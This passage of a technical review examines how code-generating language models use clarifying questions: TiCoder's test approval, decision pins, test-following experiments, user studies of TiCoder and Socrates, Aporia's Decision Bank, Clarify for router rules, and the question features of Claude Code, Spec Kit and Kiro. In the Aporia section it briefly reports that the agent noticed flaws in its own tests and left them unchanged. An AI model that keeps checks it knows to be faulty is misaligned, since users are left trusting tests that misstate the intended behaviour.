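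The paper doesn't compare pins with TiCoder, so it can't show that creating a disagreement works better than sampling a hundred programs and looking for a disagreement among them. The benchmark would suit such a comparison well. Researchers could give both methods the same model and the same number of questions, then count how often each asks about the open point. They could also report separate results for tasks on which the sampled programs collapse to a single interpretation, where pins should have their greatest advantage.

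### Whether new code follows the answer

A clarifying question helps only if the generated code follows the answer. Mitsui tested this on the tasks where the model's usual program contradicts the recorded decision. He put the decision into the prompt either as a pin or as a general rule such as "invalid input must raise an exception". The general rule worked on 9 of 10 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 10 of 11 with GPT-5.5. The pin worked in all five attempts at every task. Adding eleven unrelated rules to the prompt did not change this.

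However, the pin's prompt contained the same input that Mitsui used for scoring. On new inputs, the general rule worked on 8 of 9 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and all 10 with GPT-5.5. The pin again worked on all of them, so the two differed on only one task. Mitsui had decided in advance to count the pin as better only if it beat the rule on both models, and it did not meet that criterion.

One function compares the patterns in two lists, and the recorded decision was to raise an error if their lengths differ. Under the general rule, a model often treated lists of different lengths as valid and returned False. Mitsui then replaced the general rule with "if the lengths differ, raise ValueError", and this more specific rule did as well as the pin on every task and with both models. He concludes that pins have not been shown to work better than prose that states when it applies.

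*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* describes a larger and stricter experiment. The researchers wrote 20 vague requests, each compatible with two rules, and made six sets of examples for each request. For instance, "Remove duplicates from a list" doesn't specify the order of the result. The tests in one prompt show that `[3, 1, 3, 2]` should become `[3, 1, 2]`, which keeps the original order, while those in the other show that it should become `[1, 2, 3]`, which is sorted. The two prompts differ only in their expected outputs. The researchers then ran each program on at least 30 new inputs and counted the model as switching rules only if it followed the rule shown by the tests in both cases.

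In the table, rule A is usually the one that the models choose without any tests. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Rule B with no tests | Rule A from tests | Rule B from tests | Rule B in words | Switches correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.0 | 73.9 | 21.1 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8 | 65.3 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.8 | 88.1 | 32.5 | 88.6 | 24.2 |
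| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.0 | 92.5 | 66.9 | 100.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.7 | 95.6 | 70.3 | 100.0 | 65.8 |

The two largest models implement either rule every time when the prompt states it in words, so they can write the programs. When three tests replace the written rule, Qwen3.8-27B follows rule B only 70.3% of the time. It is much more reliable when the tests support the reading it would probably have chosen without them.

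An answer is most valuable when it contradicts the model's usual reading. If it confirms that reading, the model would have written the right program without asking. The figures for rule B are therefore a better guide to the value of an answered test than the average of the two rules.

Pins worked every time in Mitsui's experiment, while tests often failed in the paired experiment. This may be partly because Mitsui's models are different and probably much stronger. The paired experiment also switched off the models' reasoning mode and required a program to be right on all the new inputs. In addition, a pin names the point in words before giving the test, so a model that reads "treatment of a negative radius" doesn't have to infer what the example is about. Neither study compared pins with and without this label, so its effect is unknown.

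The comparison between tests and words is also somewhat unequal, because the written rule gives the model the full answer, whereas with tests it must infer the general rule from three examples. This is a limitation of tests, but users don't always state complete rules either. The reply "reject invalid input", for example, leaves the same uncertainty that caused the failures in Mitsui's experiment.

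Following tests closely also has a risk, because the user may answer wrongly. In a companion to the paired experiment, adding tests with incorrect outputs to MBPP and HumanEval prompts lowered Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on both benchmarks, compared with adding correct tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which followed tests much less often in the paired experiment, lost only about 10 points. The incorrect outputs contradicted the written request, so a model had some reason to ignore them. A user's mistake about a point the request leaves ambiguous would be harder for the model to detect.

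### Removing programs or changing the prompt

An assistant can either run an answered test on the programs it already has and remove those that fail, as TiCoder does, or add the test to the prompt and have the model write a new program. Suppose the user wants `[3, 1, 3, 2]` to become `[1, 2, 3]`. Removing failing programs guarantees that every remaining program returns this result for this input, but if the model wrote only programs that keep the original order, none will remain. With the test in the prompt, the model can write a program that sorts, but the new program may still fail the test.

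Fakhoury and colleagues compared the two uses in their TiCoder experiments. Pruning after one approve/reject answer gave an accuracy of 81.56%, about the same as the 80.88% from putting all of the benchmark's validation tests in the prompt. A single yes or no contains less information about the intended behaviour than those tests, so pruning used its information more effectively.

The result may not come from the answer alone, because TiCoder also chooses from up to 100 programs and uses the remaining generated tests to rank them, which can improve accuracy even without a user. A fairer comparison would use the same number of programs in both conditions and then run the tests on the programs written from the longer prompt. The difference of 0.68 points is too small to show that either method is better in general.

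The choice of test also matters more for pruning than for prompting. In another part of the paired-intervention study, the researchers chose sets of three tests that caught either many or few faulty programs. The stronger sets caught 92.3% of the faulty programs not used in the selection, and the weaker sets caught 62.0%. But when the researchers put these tests in a prompt, the stronger sets changed the accuracy of the new code by between −0.6 and +1.1 percentage points, depending on the model. For one model, the uncertainty allows a gain of up to 5 points. Nearly all the faulty programs were correct solutions with one small edit, so they may not resemble programs based on a different reading of the task.

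A test that TiCoder ranks highly for pruning candidate programs may not be the best example for teaching a model the rule. If the task is to remove duplicates from a list, a long list might separate the candidates just as well as a short one, but the short list makes it easier to see that the result should be sorted. No one seems to have chosen clarifying tests for both purposes.

An assistant can combine the two uses, as the method of Kobalczyk and colleagues does. This lets it recover from a collapse if the new programs follow a reading that was absent from the first sample, but it still can't guarantee the right behaviour on other inputs.

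Generating more programs may not be enough if the model consistently fails to infer what the tests are meant to show. In the paired experiment, Qwen3.8-27B switched correctly on all six sets of examples in every run for nine of the 20 requests, but it never switched for three others. The experiment used almost no randomness, so a more varied sample might do better. A written rule would be a more direct remedy, since the same model followed every rule stated in words in the prompt. With decision pins, the assistant already has a description of the open point and could ask the model to describe the chosen reading as well.

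If a function can return values other than True or False, a rejected test is harder to use in a prompt than in pruning, because the right output is still unknown. The experiments with pins and paired rules both gave the model a correct output, so they don't show how well it would follow an instruction such as "the result must not be `[3, 1, 2]`".

Stored tests also help after the assistant has written the code, when a later instruction may undo an earlier decision. In Mitsui's experiment, one rule required a function to preserve the numeric type of its input, so `octagonal_number(3.5)` should return 29.75. When he added eleven other rules, both models began to reject 3.5 as invalid. He traced this to the rule that invalid input must raise an exception, which the models had applied to all non-integers.

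He then gave the models the text of the rules and asked which existing rules conflicted with the one about numeric types. Neither model found the conflict in five attempts, but running the stored test revealed it immediately. Such conflicts were rare in his experiments. He found 3 damaged decisions in 51 combinations of task and model with the unrelated rules, and another 3 in 51 with rules he had written to contradict the stored ones. When he repeated the test on decisions that override a model's usual choice, he found none in 19. The tasks share no code, so these results can't be used to estimate how often decisions would conflict in a larger program.

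## Studies with people who answer test questions

The benchmark experiments assume a user who always knows the right answer. Few studies have checked how well people answer test questions, and the most direct evidence comes from Fakhoury and colleagues' user study of TiCoder. Programmers found the right program about twice as often when they approved or rejected tests as when they had no tests. They did worse when they had to work out the expected outputs themselves, although answers that gave the output scored higher in simulation.

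### The TiCoder study

Fifteen programmers took part. Six worked in industry and nine in academia, and eleven of them had more than five years of experience with Python. Each completed three tasks, adapted from MBPP, during a video call of about 45 minutes. The tasks asked for functions that do the following:

- Return true if a string consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore.
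- Find the smallest number missing from a sorted list of integers, starting from 0.
- Find the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers in a list.

For each task, the researchers prepared five programs: four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5-turbo and the correct one from MBPP. Participants had up to 15 minutes to decide which of the programs they saw, if any, was correct. They could copy and run the code, but they couldn't change the request.

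Participants used a different assistant for each task. The control assistant showed all five programs at once. The approve/reject assistant first showed two tests, asked whether each should pass, and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The output assistant showed only the inputs of these tests and asked participants to type in the results. After two correct answers, three or four programs remained. The researchers assigned assistants to tasks with a Latin square, which pairs each assistant with each task equally often.

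After each task, participants rated their workload on five scales from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

| Average | No tests | Approve/reject | Output | Significantly different from no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 | Approve/reject (p = 0.001) |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 | Neither |
| Total workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 | Both (p = 0.007 and 0.012) |
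| Mental demand (0–20) | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 | Both (p = 0.001 and 0.004) |
| Stress (0–20) | 8.3 | 3.8 | 6.4 | Approve/reject (p = 0.02) |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Neither |

The time includes answering the tests, so the extra questions did not noticeably slow people down. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the workload fell because participants had fewer programs to read and could use the tests as a starting point for checking that code.

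The published averages don't quite fit a design in which all 15 participants used each assistant once, because the share correct with approve/reject questions would then be a multiple of 1/15, and 0.84 is not. The averages do fit 15 sessions without tests, 13 with approve/reject questions and 17 with output questions. Participants would then have been correct in 6 of 15, 11 of 13 and 11 of 17 sessions.

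On these counts, Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for approve/reject questions against no tests, and about 0.4 for approve/reject questions against output questions. Unlike the researchers' own analysis, this test doesn't account for the same people using all three assistants. Approve/reject questions probably do help compared with no tests, but the difference between the two forms of answer could easily be due to chance.

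### Approving an output and producing one

The clearest difference between the two forms came from one test in the missing-number task. The approve/reject assistant showed:

`find_First_Missing([1,2,4,6]) == 0`

Everyone who saw this test approved it. They were right, because the count starts at 0 and the list doesn't contain 0. When the output assistant showed the same input without the answer 0, half of the participants typed 3, the first gap inside the list. The assistant then removed the correct program.

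This one question may explain most of the gap between 84% and 64%. Five people seem to have used the output assistant on the underscore task, which leaves 12 sessions for the other two tasks. If six of those were on the missing-number task, three people typed 3. If they had typed 0 instead and gone on to find the correct program, people answering output questions would have succeeded in 14 of 17 sessions, or 82%.

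In the underscore task, both proposed outputs were wrong. One test gave True as the output for `"Hello_world"`. Everyone using the approve/reject assistant rejected it, while one of the five people who had to supply the output typed True. In the product task, everyone answered the tests correctly, but two people using the output assistant then chose a wrong program.

The paper reports no case in which a participant approved a wrong output, but the study hardly tested for this. The wrong output `"Hello_world"` has a capital letter that clearly violates the request, and the harder test, about the missing number, came with the right output. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that participants might not have noticed the error if the assistant had proposed 3. Someone who would have typed 3 unprompted would probably have approved it too. Showing an output may therefore help users when it is correct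 but reinforce their mistake when it contains the same one.

The study's participants had to produce every output themselves, whereas users of TiCoder-Output in the benchmark runs supply an output only after rejecting a proposed one. With the benchmark version, participants would have seen the 0 and probably approved it, so the 64% may underestimate how well that version works with people.

On the counts above, at least four of the 34 outputs participants typed were wrong, or about 12%. This is below the error rate of about 24% at which output answers lost their advantage in the theoretical example with 16 programs. But that example assumed an assistant that allows for mistakes, which TiCoder does not.

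### What the TiCoder study leaves open

The control group got no questions, so the study shows that test questions are better than no clarification, but not that they are better than free-form questions.

The task descriptions also left little to clarify. MBPP's original request for the underscore function leaves out the number of sequences, but the study's version specifies two sequences and a single underscore. Participants already knew what the function should do and had to find the program that did it, so the study mainly measures how well tests help people check code, rather than how well tests uncover unstated intent. If an assistant had asked about the number of sequences in prose, participants could have copied the answer from the task description.

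Participants who were shown tests had other advantages over the control group. They had fewer programs to choose from, but this can't explain the whole effect, because the chance of picking the right program at random rises only from 20% to between 25% and 33%. They also had two ready-made tests to run on the remaining programs, which may have mattered more, since people in the control group had trouble thinking of their own. Three people in the control group failed the underscore task. Two had written tests that didn't expose the bug in the program they chose, and the third had not run any of the code. Adding a group that received the two tests as plain examples, without questions or pruning, would show how much the questions themselves contributed.

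To make sure the method could work, the researchers also included a correct program in every task and chose tests that caught one or two of the faulty ones. TiCoder can't guarantee either condition in normal use. The large share of faulty programs also made the task unusually hard without tests, so people using a model that writes mostly correct programs would gain less from them.

Later accounts make the study sound somewhat stronger than it was. *Intent Formalization*, by Shuvendu Lahiri, who co-wrote the study, describes the participants as "15 professional developers", but the study's table lists nine of them as academics. The article also reports that most participants preferred TiCoder, but the study doesn't mention any measure of preference.

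In the interviews about the product task, people in the control group struggled to explain what they didn't understand about an "increasing contiguous subsequence". One of them first asked whether the function multiplied just two neighbouring numbers. The interviewer replied without giving a concrete example, and the participant then asked whether 1, 2, 4, 1 would give 1 × 2 × 4. People who had already seen tests could refer to them when they asked similar questions. This is a small observation, but an example may make it easier to discuss a rule in words, which is a reason to combine tests with prose.

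### Multiple-choice questions about behaviour

If people make mistakes when they produce outputs, an assistant can instead let them choose between descriptions of what the program should do. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a system that does this.

A Socrates question consists of a condition φ on the input and several possible properties of the output, ψ₁ to ψₖ. For example, φ might be that a table contains several rows for the same user, and the options might be that the program returns one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Choosing an option ψᵢ keeps only the programs whose output satisfies ψᵢ whenever the input satisfies φ. Logicians write this requirement on a program P as {φ} P {ψᵢ} and call it a Hoare triple.

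Socrates requires every candidate program to match exactly one option. It chooses questions by the minimax rule, so that even the least helpful answer removes many candidates, with a penalty for complicated questions. It builds a question as follows:

1. For each pair of candidate programs, find conditions on the input that guarantee different outputs.
2. Combine some of these into one condition that separates as many pairs as possible and is still short.
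3. Work out what each program does under that condition, and group the programs into a few options of similar size, usually three or four.
4. Find the shortest description that distinguishes each group from the others.
5. Have GPT-4o translate the condition and the options into English.

The paper gives an example with three programs that add up the two columns of a table. One keeps every row, another first removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and a third first removes rows with a zero there. Socrates asks about a table with two rows whose first column contains −1 and 0. The options are:

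- The result has two rows.
- The result has one row, which starts with 0.
- The result has one row, which starts with −1.

Each option matches one program, so any answer is enough to identify the right one. The user doesn't need to calculate the sums or type out the resulting table, and the question doesn't specify the numbers in the second column.

Such questions combine features of tests and prose. The user reads English and can choose a general rule, while the computer uses the logical version and can apply the answer to each program without interpreting a reply. The English translation is the weak point, because Socrates doesn't check it. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of mistranslation negligible because the logical statements use a small vocabulary.

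### The Socrates user study

Eighteen computer science students with programming experience took part. The tasks came from four areas: transforming tables, transforming JSON (a text format for nested data), editing batches of images and searching for images. Each participant did two tasks in each of three areas, one with Socrates and one with an older system that asks for the correct output. For tables and JSON, the older system was SampleSy, an implementation of the minimax method by Ji and colleagues. For images, it was SmartLabel, which extends that approach to programs that use image recognition.

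Participants read a short description of the task, saw an example with its result, and had two minutes to ask questions. Then they answered all of the system's questions. The table shows how often their answers agreed with the program they were supposed to have in mind, and the average time per answer.

| Area | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, output | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, output |
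|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

Barnaby and colleagues describe the overall difference as a 38% gain in accuracy. This gain is relative and corresponds to 24.4 percentage points (p = 0.00004). Time differed significantly only for tables, where typing out a result took 38 seconds longer.

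Some mistakes were slips. In a table task about messages, one participant recorded two messages for an address instead of three. In an image task, participants had to find a small, partly hidden bicycle in the background. The system's image recognition had also missed two other bicycles, which made it less clear what to select.

Other mistakes may have been reasonable readings of an incomplete description. One JSON task asked for a list that maps each object's name to its id, but one object had no id. The intended program listed it with the value `null`, while a participant left it out. The study counts this as an error, although a real user might have preferred to omit the object. With a multiple-choice question, the participant would at least have known that there was a decision to make.

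In the TiCoder study, people who only had to judge a proposed output also avoided the mistakes made by people who had to produce one. Some of Socrates' advantage might therefore come from not making users produce outputs, and an approve/reject question could offer that too. The Socrates study doesn't compare multiple choice with approve/reject questions.

### From tables and images to ordinary code

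The largest gains in accuracy were in the image tasks, where people had to spot and select objects in a photo. Socrates saves people from having to do this by describing an imaginary photo in words, such as one with three people who differ in hair colour, expression and position. A programmer who answers questions about a Python function rarely faces this difficulty, so the 30-point gains with images are weak evidence about ordinary code.

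Tables and JSON are more relevant, since many functions process lists and nested data. The gain was about 24 points for JSON but only 7 for tables. Multiple choice would not save much effort for a function that returns a single number or True/False, because there is little to type. It could still prevent errors like the one with the missing number, because the options would include both 0 and 3, or the rules behind them.

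Such questions would be harder to build for general code. To work in a new area, Socrates needs a way to generate candidate programs, a vocabulary for describing inputs and outputs, and a tool that can derive what each program does under a given condition. Barnaby and colleagues used small special-purpose languages, for which this is feasible. Even there, Socrates only follows loops for a fixed number of steps, so the researchers checked the final programs by hand. A Python program may call libraries, read files or change stored data, which makes its behaviour much harder to derive.

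A language model could suggest the options instead, as in CONTRA, where it writes two plausible answers to a question. This would work for any kind of code, but it wouldn't guarantee that every candidate matches exactly one option.

How the options are built also matters. When Barnaby and colleagues used any condition that separates two programs instead of choosing one carefully, the number of questions doubled. When they used a simpler method for finding short descriptions, the descriptions nearly tripled in length. They didn't test whether users make more mistakes with the longer descriptions.

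### What wrong answers cost

In a separate experiment with a simulated user who never makes mistakes, Socrates found the right program for all 157 tasks. SampleSy found it for 77.5% of the table and JSON tasks, and SmartLabel for 85.5% of the image tasks. Most of the older systems' failures occurred because they compare programs only on a fixed set of inputs, and programs that agree on all of these can still differ on other inputs.

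Socrates' perfect score depends on perfect answers. If every mistake removes the right program and mistakes are independent, an error rate of e leaves the right program a probability of (1 − e)^m of surviving m questions, which is 59% for five questions at an error rate of 10%. Combining the accuracy of the people in the Socrates study with the average number of questions in the simulation gives a rough idea of what might happen with real users:

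| Area | Questions, multiple choice | Right program survives | Questions, output | Right program survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 4.4 | 75% | 5.1 | 48% |
| JSON | 5.6 | 25% | 2.6 | 20% |
| Image editing | 4.1 | 60% | 3.7 | 13% |
| Image search | 4.0 | 73% | 4.5 | 8% |

These figures are estimates, not measurements. People probably make more mistakes on some tasks than on others, in which case the right program would be kept more often than the table suggests. Still, the estimates show that around 90% accuracy per answer is not enough if every answer is final. The number of questions also matters. For JSON, people answered multiple-choice questions much more accurately, but Socrates asked more than twice as many questions, which cancels out most of the benefit.

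The simplest way to limit the damage from wrong answers is to let users skip questions. Suppose that users are sure of their answers to eight questions in ten and get 2% of those wrong, but are unsure about the other two and get 42% of those wrong. Their overall error rate is then 10%. If they skip the questions they are unsure about, the chance that the right program is still a candidate after five questions rises from 59% to 92%, but one question in five provides no information.

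Letting people skip a question only helps if they know when they are unsure. In the TiCoder study, participants were less accurate with output questions than with approve/reject questions, but their average confidence was the same. Those who typed 3 for the missing number may have had no doubts about it, in which case a skip button would not have helped them.

The assistant can also lower the probability of programs that conflict with an answer instead of removing them. Suppose there are two equally likely programs and users are wrong 10% of the time. After each answer, the assistant multiplies the probability of the program that fits it by 0.9 and that of the other program by 0.1, then rescales the two to add up to 1. If the user's first answer is wrong, the probability of the right program falls to 10%. One correct answer to another question that separates the two programs brings it back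 to 50%, and a second brings it to 90%.

Wrong answers increase the number of questions needed. A yes/no answer with a 10% error rate provides at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so identifying one of 16 equally likely programs takes roughly eight questions instead of four. Reducing errors therefore helps a lot. With four equally likely options and mistakes spread evenly among the wrong ones, an answer that is right 88.5% of the time provides about 1.3 bits, compared with only about 0.5 for one that is right 64.1% of the time.

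The assistant can also repeat each question until two answers agree. This lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8% and gives the right program an 87% chance of remaining a candidate after five questions, but the user has to give about 11 answers instead of five. This calculation, like the one for lower probabilities, also assumes that mistakes are independent. Someone who thinks that "missing" means a gap inside the list will type 3 every time and make the same mistake on similar lists.

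Asking about the same point in a different form would be more useful. After the user types 3, the assistant could show both 0 and 3 and ask which is right, perhaps with a short explanation of each. In the TiCoder study, everyone who saw the 0 accepted it, although nobody had to choose between 0 and a tempting alternative. To save effort, the assistant could ask again only when an answer would remove programs that previously seemed very likely to be right.

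### Studies of questions in prose

Studies of free-form questions with human participants have mostly measured other things. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) built an assistant that detects vague requests and asks about them in prose. They trained the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT on almost 10,000 examples of requests and clarifying questions written by GPT-4o-mini. Undergraduate research assistants with two to four years of coding experience then compared the assistant's questions with those of the same model without this training.

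They preferred the trained model's questions in 68% of cases for precision and focus, in 53% for how easily the request could be rewritten from the question, and in 45% for how well the question fitted the task. Many of the other ratings were ties. Darji and Lutellier call the effects large in their summary but report medium and small effects in their detailed results, which are probably the better guide.

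In a second comparison, ten students read 50 pairs of conversations. One conversation in each pair included a clarifying question and a reply, while in the other the model answered the vague request directly. The students preferred the final answer after clarification for its precision and focus in 82% of cases. They judged it more correct in 66% of cases and less correct in none.

These ratings probably overstate the benefit of asking. A language model wrote the replies to the clarifying questions, so no student had to explain what they wanted. The replies also added details that the other conversation lacked. In the paper's example, the reply specifies that a function should return a name, an email address and an id. A reader would prefer an answer that includes these fields, even though the model was not given them in the other conversation. The students also judged correctness by reading,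 not by running hidden tests. The study shows that people like the questions and the more specific answers that follow, but it did not measure how accurately they would answer such questions themselves.

In the ClarifyGPT experiment, Mu and colleagues had people answer questions in prose, three for each problem, but these participants could see the benchmark's tests. The experiment therefore measures how well people can turn tests into written answers and how well a model can use those answers.

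A search found no study in which people answered both test questions and free-form questions about the same requests, though one may exist. Such a study would be hard to design because researchers must show participants what the code should do without giving away the answers. If participants read a full description, as in the TiCoder study, they can copy the answer to a free-form question but have to work out the answer to a test question. If they see examples, as in the ClarifyGPT experiment, the reverse is true.

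Researchers could get around this by letting participants use a finished program for a while, without seeing its code or a description, and then having them ask an assistant to recreate it. They could also have programmers bring requests from their own work and judge the final code themselves. Half of the participants could answer test questions and the other half prose questions about the same ambiguities, and the researchers could compare the final programs, the time spent and the number of wrong answers.

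## Reports from larger software and coding agents

The test questions in the previous studies are about single functions, whose inputs and outputs fit on one line. In a web application, the result can also depend on who is logged in and what the database contains, and one feature may involve many decisions. Systems built for such software mostly ask questions in prose and use tests to check the code afterwards.

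### Aporia: questions in prose, tests in the background

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, describe an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code that asks programmers about a new feature before writing it. It runs three copies of the coding agent Claude Code and works like this:

1. The programmer enters a goal, such as restricting who can see the details of a paper submitted to a conference.
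2. One agent writes yes/no questions, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Aporia shows five at a time, with arguments for each answer and links to relevant code.
3. The programmer answers or dismisses each question and can add a comment. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and the programmer can add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about.
4. Another agent writes a set of tests for each decision.
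5. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, the last agent writes the code, and Aporia runs the tests on it.

TiCoder shows the user a test and infers their intent from the answer, whereas Aporia gets the answer in prose and writes tests from it. This lets a user state a general rule in a comment, for example that reviewers shouldn't see the authors' names. But users don't have to approve the tests, so an agent that misunderstands a decision can write tests for the wrong behaviour. In the study, Aporia occasionally detected flaws in its own tests but left them unchanged to preserve the user's intent. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest turning such flaws into new questions, but have not tried this.

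Pilot studies influenced the form of both the questions and the tests. Yes/no questions with optional comments worked better than making participants write every answer themselves. Full tests overwhelmed people, so Aporia hides the code and shows a short summary:

`reviewer_a (assigned to papers 2 & 3) + GET /papers/3 -> 200`

This means that a reviewer assigned to paper 3 can open its page, since 200 is the standard web code for success.

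### What the Aporia study measured

The fourteen participants were two undergraduates, six graduate students and six professional software engineers. Each added two features to an existing conference-management application, one that restricted access to papers and one that suggested suitable reviewers. They built one feature with Aporia and the other with Claude Code's usual planning workflow, and had 25 minutes for each. Both assistants used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

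Afterwards, participants described the rules they had implemented, without looking at the code or the application. The researchers split each description into small rules, such as whether authors can see the reviewers' names, and compared them with the code.

| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules described | 10.93 | 10.43 | 0.68 |
| Described rules that matched the code | 94% | 88% | < 0.001 |
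| Described rules that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% | < 0.001 |
| Rules in the code that the description left out | 1.71 | 2.57 | 0.124 |

The paper reports that contradictions were 79% less likely with Aporia, but the averages in the table suggest a reduction of about 61%. That is roughly 7 contradictions with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code, out of about 150 described rules each. The 79% figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and the order of the sessions. As described, the model doesn't account for several rules coming from the same person, so its p-values are probably too low.

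These results show that people better understood what their code did, but not that the code was closer to what they wanted. The study used no hidden tests, and someone who accepted a poor decision and remembered it would still get full marks. It also can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the Decision Bank or the tests.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine said it raised points they hadn't considered. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the assistants. However, four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Users asked to approve or reject tests could do the same.

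The tests were the least popular part of Aporia, with an average rating of 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the Decision Bank and 4.1 for the questions. Eleven of the 14 participants said they did not always engage with either assistant's tests. One found them too verbose to check. With both assistants, people mainly checked their work by trying out the application.

Five participants used Aporia's tests to decide what to check, even if they didn't read the code. All five were among the eleven who did not always engage with the tests. One read the names of the test suites aloud to remember what had changed, then went to the relevant page of the application.

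People may still read a test when they are asked to approve it. TiCoder shows one test at a time and waits for an answer, whereas Aporia's users had already answered the question and could continue without reading any tests. But if a test is so long that people read only a summary, they are approving the summary, and something else has to check that the test matches it.

### A correct rule in the wrong place

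A new piece of network configuration can be correct by itself and still have the wrong effect because of where it is placed. A route map is an ordered list of rules for which routes a router accepts from its neighbours or passes on to them, and the router applies only the first rule that matches each route. An access control list works the same way for data packets.

*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network operator who wants to permit routes that carry the tag 300:3 and lead to a certain block of addresses. GPT-4 writes this rule correctly, but the route map already has a rule that denies routes passing through certain other networks. Some routes match both rules, and the router permits them if the new rule comes first and denies them if it comes last. The operator didn't specify which should happen.

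The system, Clarify, first checks the new rule in isolation. GPT-4 writes a short structured specification of the request, the operator checks it, and the network-analysis tool Batfish verifies that the rule satisfies it. Batfish then compares the two possible configurations and finds a route that they treat differently. Clarify shows the operator this route with both results, and the operator chooses one. The route is a distinguishing input with a choice among outputs, but Clarify doesn't have to sample many programs because the candidates differ only in where the new rule goes.

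For longer lists, Mondal and colleagues propose a binary search through the existing rules that overlap with the new one. If 15 rules overlap, the new rule has 16 possible positions, and the search takes four questions.

The search relies on some position giving the operator everything they want. If the new rule should override the third rule but not the tenth, no position works, because a rule placed before the third also comes before the tenth. The operator might never be asked about the tenth rule, and so would not learn of the conflict.

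The prototype can only put a rule at the top or bottom of the list, so the binary search is untested. Mondal and colleagues used the prototype to build 14 route maps for three routers in an artificial network, which took 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions about placement. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt. They report no trial with network operators and call the work "only a toy demonstration".

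They also measured how often rules overlap in two real networks. In a large cloud network, 69 of 237 access control lists contained overlapping rules that led to different actions, and 48 of these had more than 20 such overlaps. In the same network, 140 of 800 route maps had overlaps, compared with only 2 of 169 on a university campus. These figures show that rule order could often matter, but they don't measure how often operators put a new rule in the wrong place.

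### How current coding agents ask

Claude Code asks clarifying questions as multiple-choice prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, each prompt contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and applications can let users type a different answer. The questions are especially common in plan mode, where the agent explores the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. Options can include a visual preview, for example of a page layout, but the documentation doesn't describe options that show the result of running code.

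Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that the developers moved away from plain-text questions because answering them seemed to take too long. Attaching questions to the plan confused the model, and a special text format was unreliable. The developers say the current version works well but doubt it is final. The article gives no measurements of users' time or the resulting code.

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, which takes a coding agent through specification, plan, tasks and implementation, with each stage producing a text document for the next. An optional command has the agent ask up to five questions about the specification, according to SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify*, a copy of the command's template. The documentation hosted by Mintlify adds that the agent ranks possible questions by impact times uncertainty and asks them one at a time.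 Users choose from several options, one of them recommended, or give a short answer, and the agent adds their answer to the specification.

The specification also contains scenarios in the form "given this state, when this happens, then expect this". These are like proposed tests, but written in prose, so a computer can't run them until someone turns them into code. GitHub calls its specifications "executable", while *Intent Formalization* calls them "informal and uncheckable". "Uncheckable" is more accurate if "executable" means that a computer can check the code against the specification without interpreting the prose.

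Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, comes closest to TiCoder. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes how it looks for ambiguity in written requirements before there is any code:

1. A language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times.
2. A solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent.
3. If nearly all the translations agree, Kiro accepts the most common one. If they vary too much, it treats the requirement as too unclear to translate.
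4. If there are a few common readings, Kiro finds a situation in which the top two differ and asks the user which one is right.

For example, "remove the record" might mean deleting it entirely, or hiding it from users but keeping it for audits. Kiro also describes specific behaviours that the requirements allow or forbid and asks whether the user intended this. To avoid showing users too many of these scenarios, a language model selects those that seem surprising.

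These are effectively proposed tests of the requirements, but the user sees them in prose and Kiro does not run them on candidate programs. They share some of the problems of proposed tests. The solver can find situations that would never occur in practice because nobody wrote down an obvious fact, such as that customers can't cancel an order before placing it. Kiro also lets a language model answer the questions for the user, which can make a requirement more precise without bringing it closer to what the user wants. Its developers report no study of whether the questions improve the final software.

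Kiro does generate executable tests, but later in the process. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes tests that check a general rule on hundreds or thousands of random inputs. When the code breaks a rule, Kiro reduces the input to the smallest one that still fails and shows the failure to the user, who may decide that the code, the test or the requirement is wrong. The failure can reveal a misunderstanding, but only after the agent has written the code. The tests are optional by default.

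None of the documentation for these three tools describes the agent asking the user to approve an executable test before it writes the code. Other coding agents may do this.

### State, changes and cost

*Intent Formalization* lists several obstacles to using TiCoder's approach in larger software. Real programs have side effects, such as sending an email, and their results can depend on stored data or on several processes running at once. This makes test questions harder to write and answer. In Aporia's example, the user has to know that the reviewer is assigned to paper 3, and the expected output shows only that the page opens, not which details it displays.

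One participant in the Aporia study wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them access the paper's PDF. A test that only opened the paper's page would have missed this.

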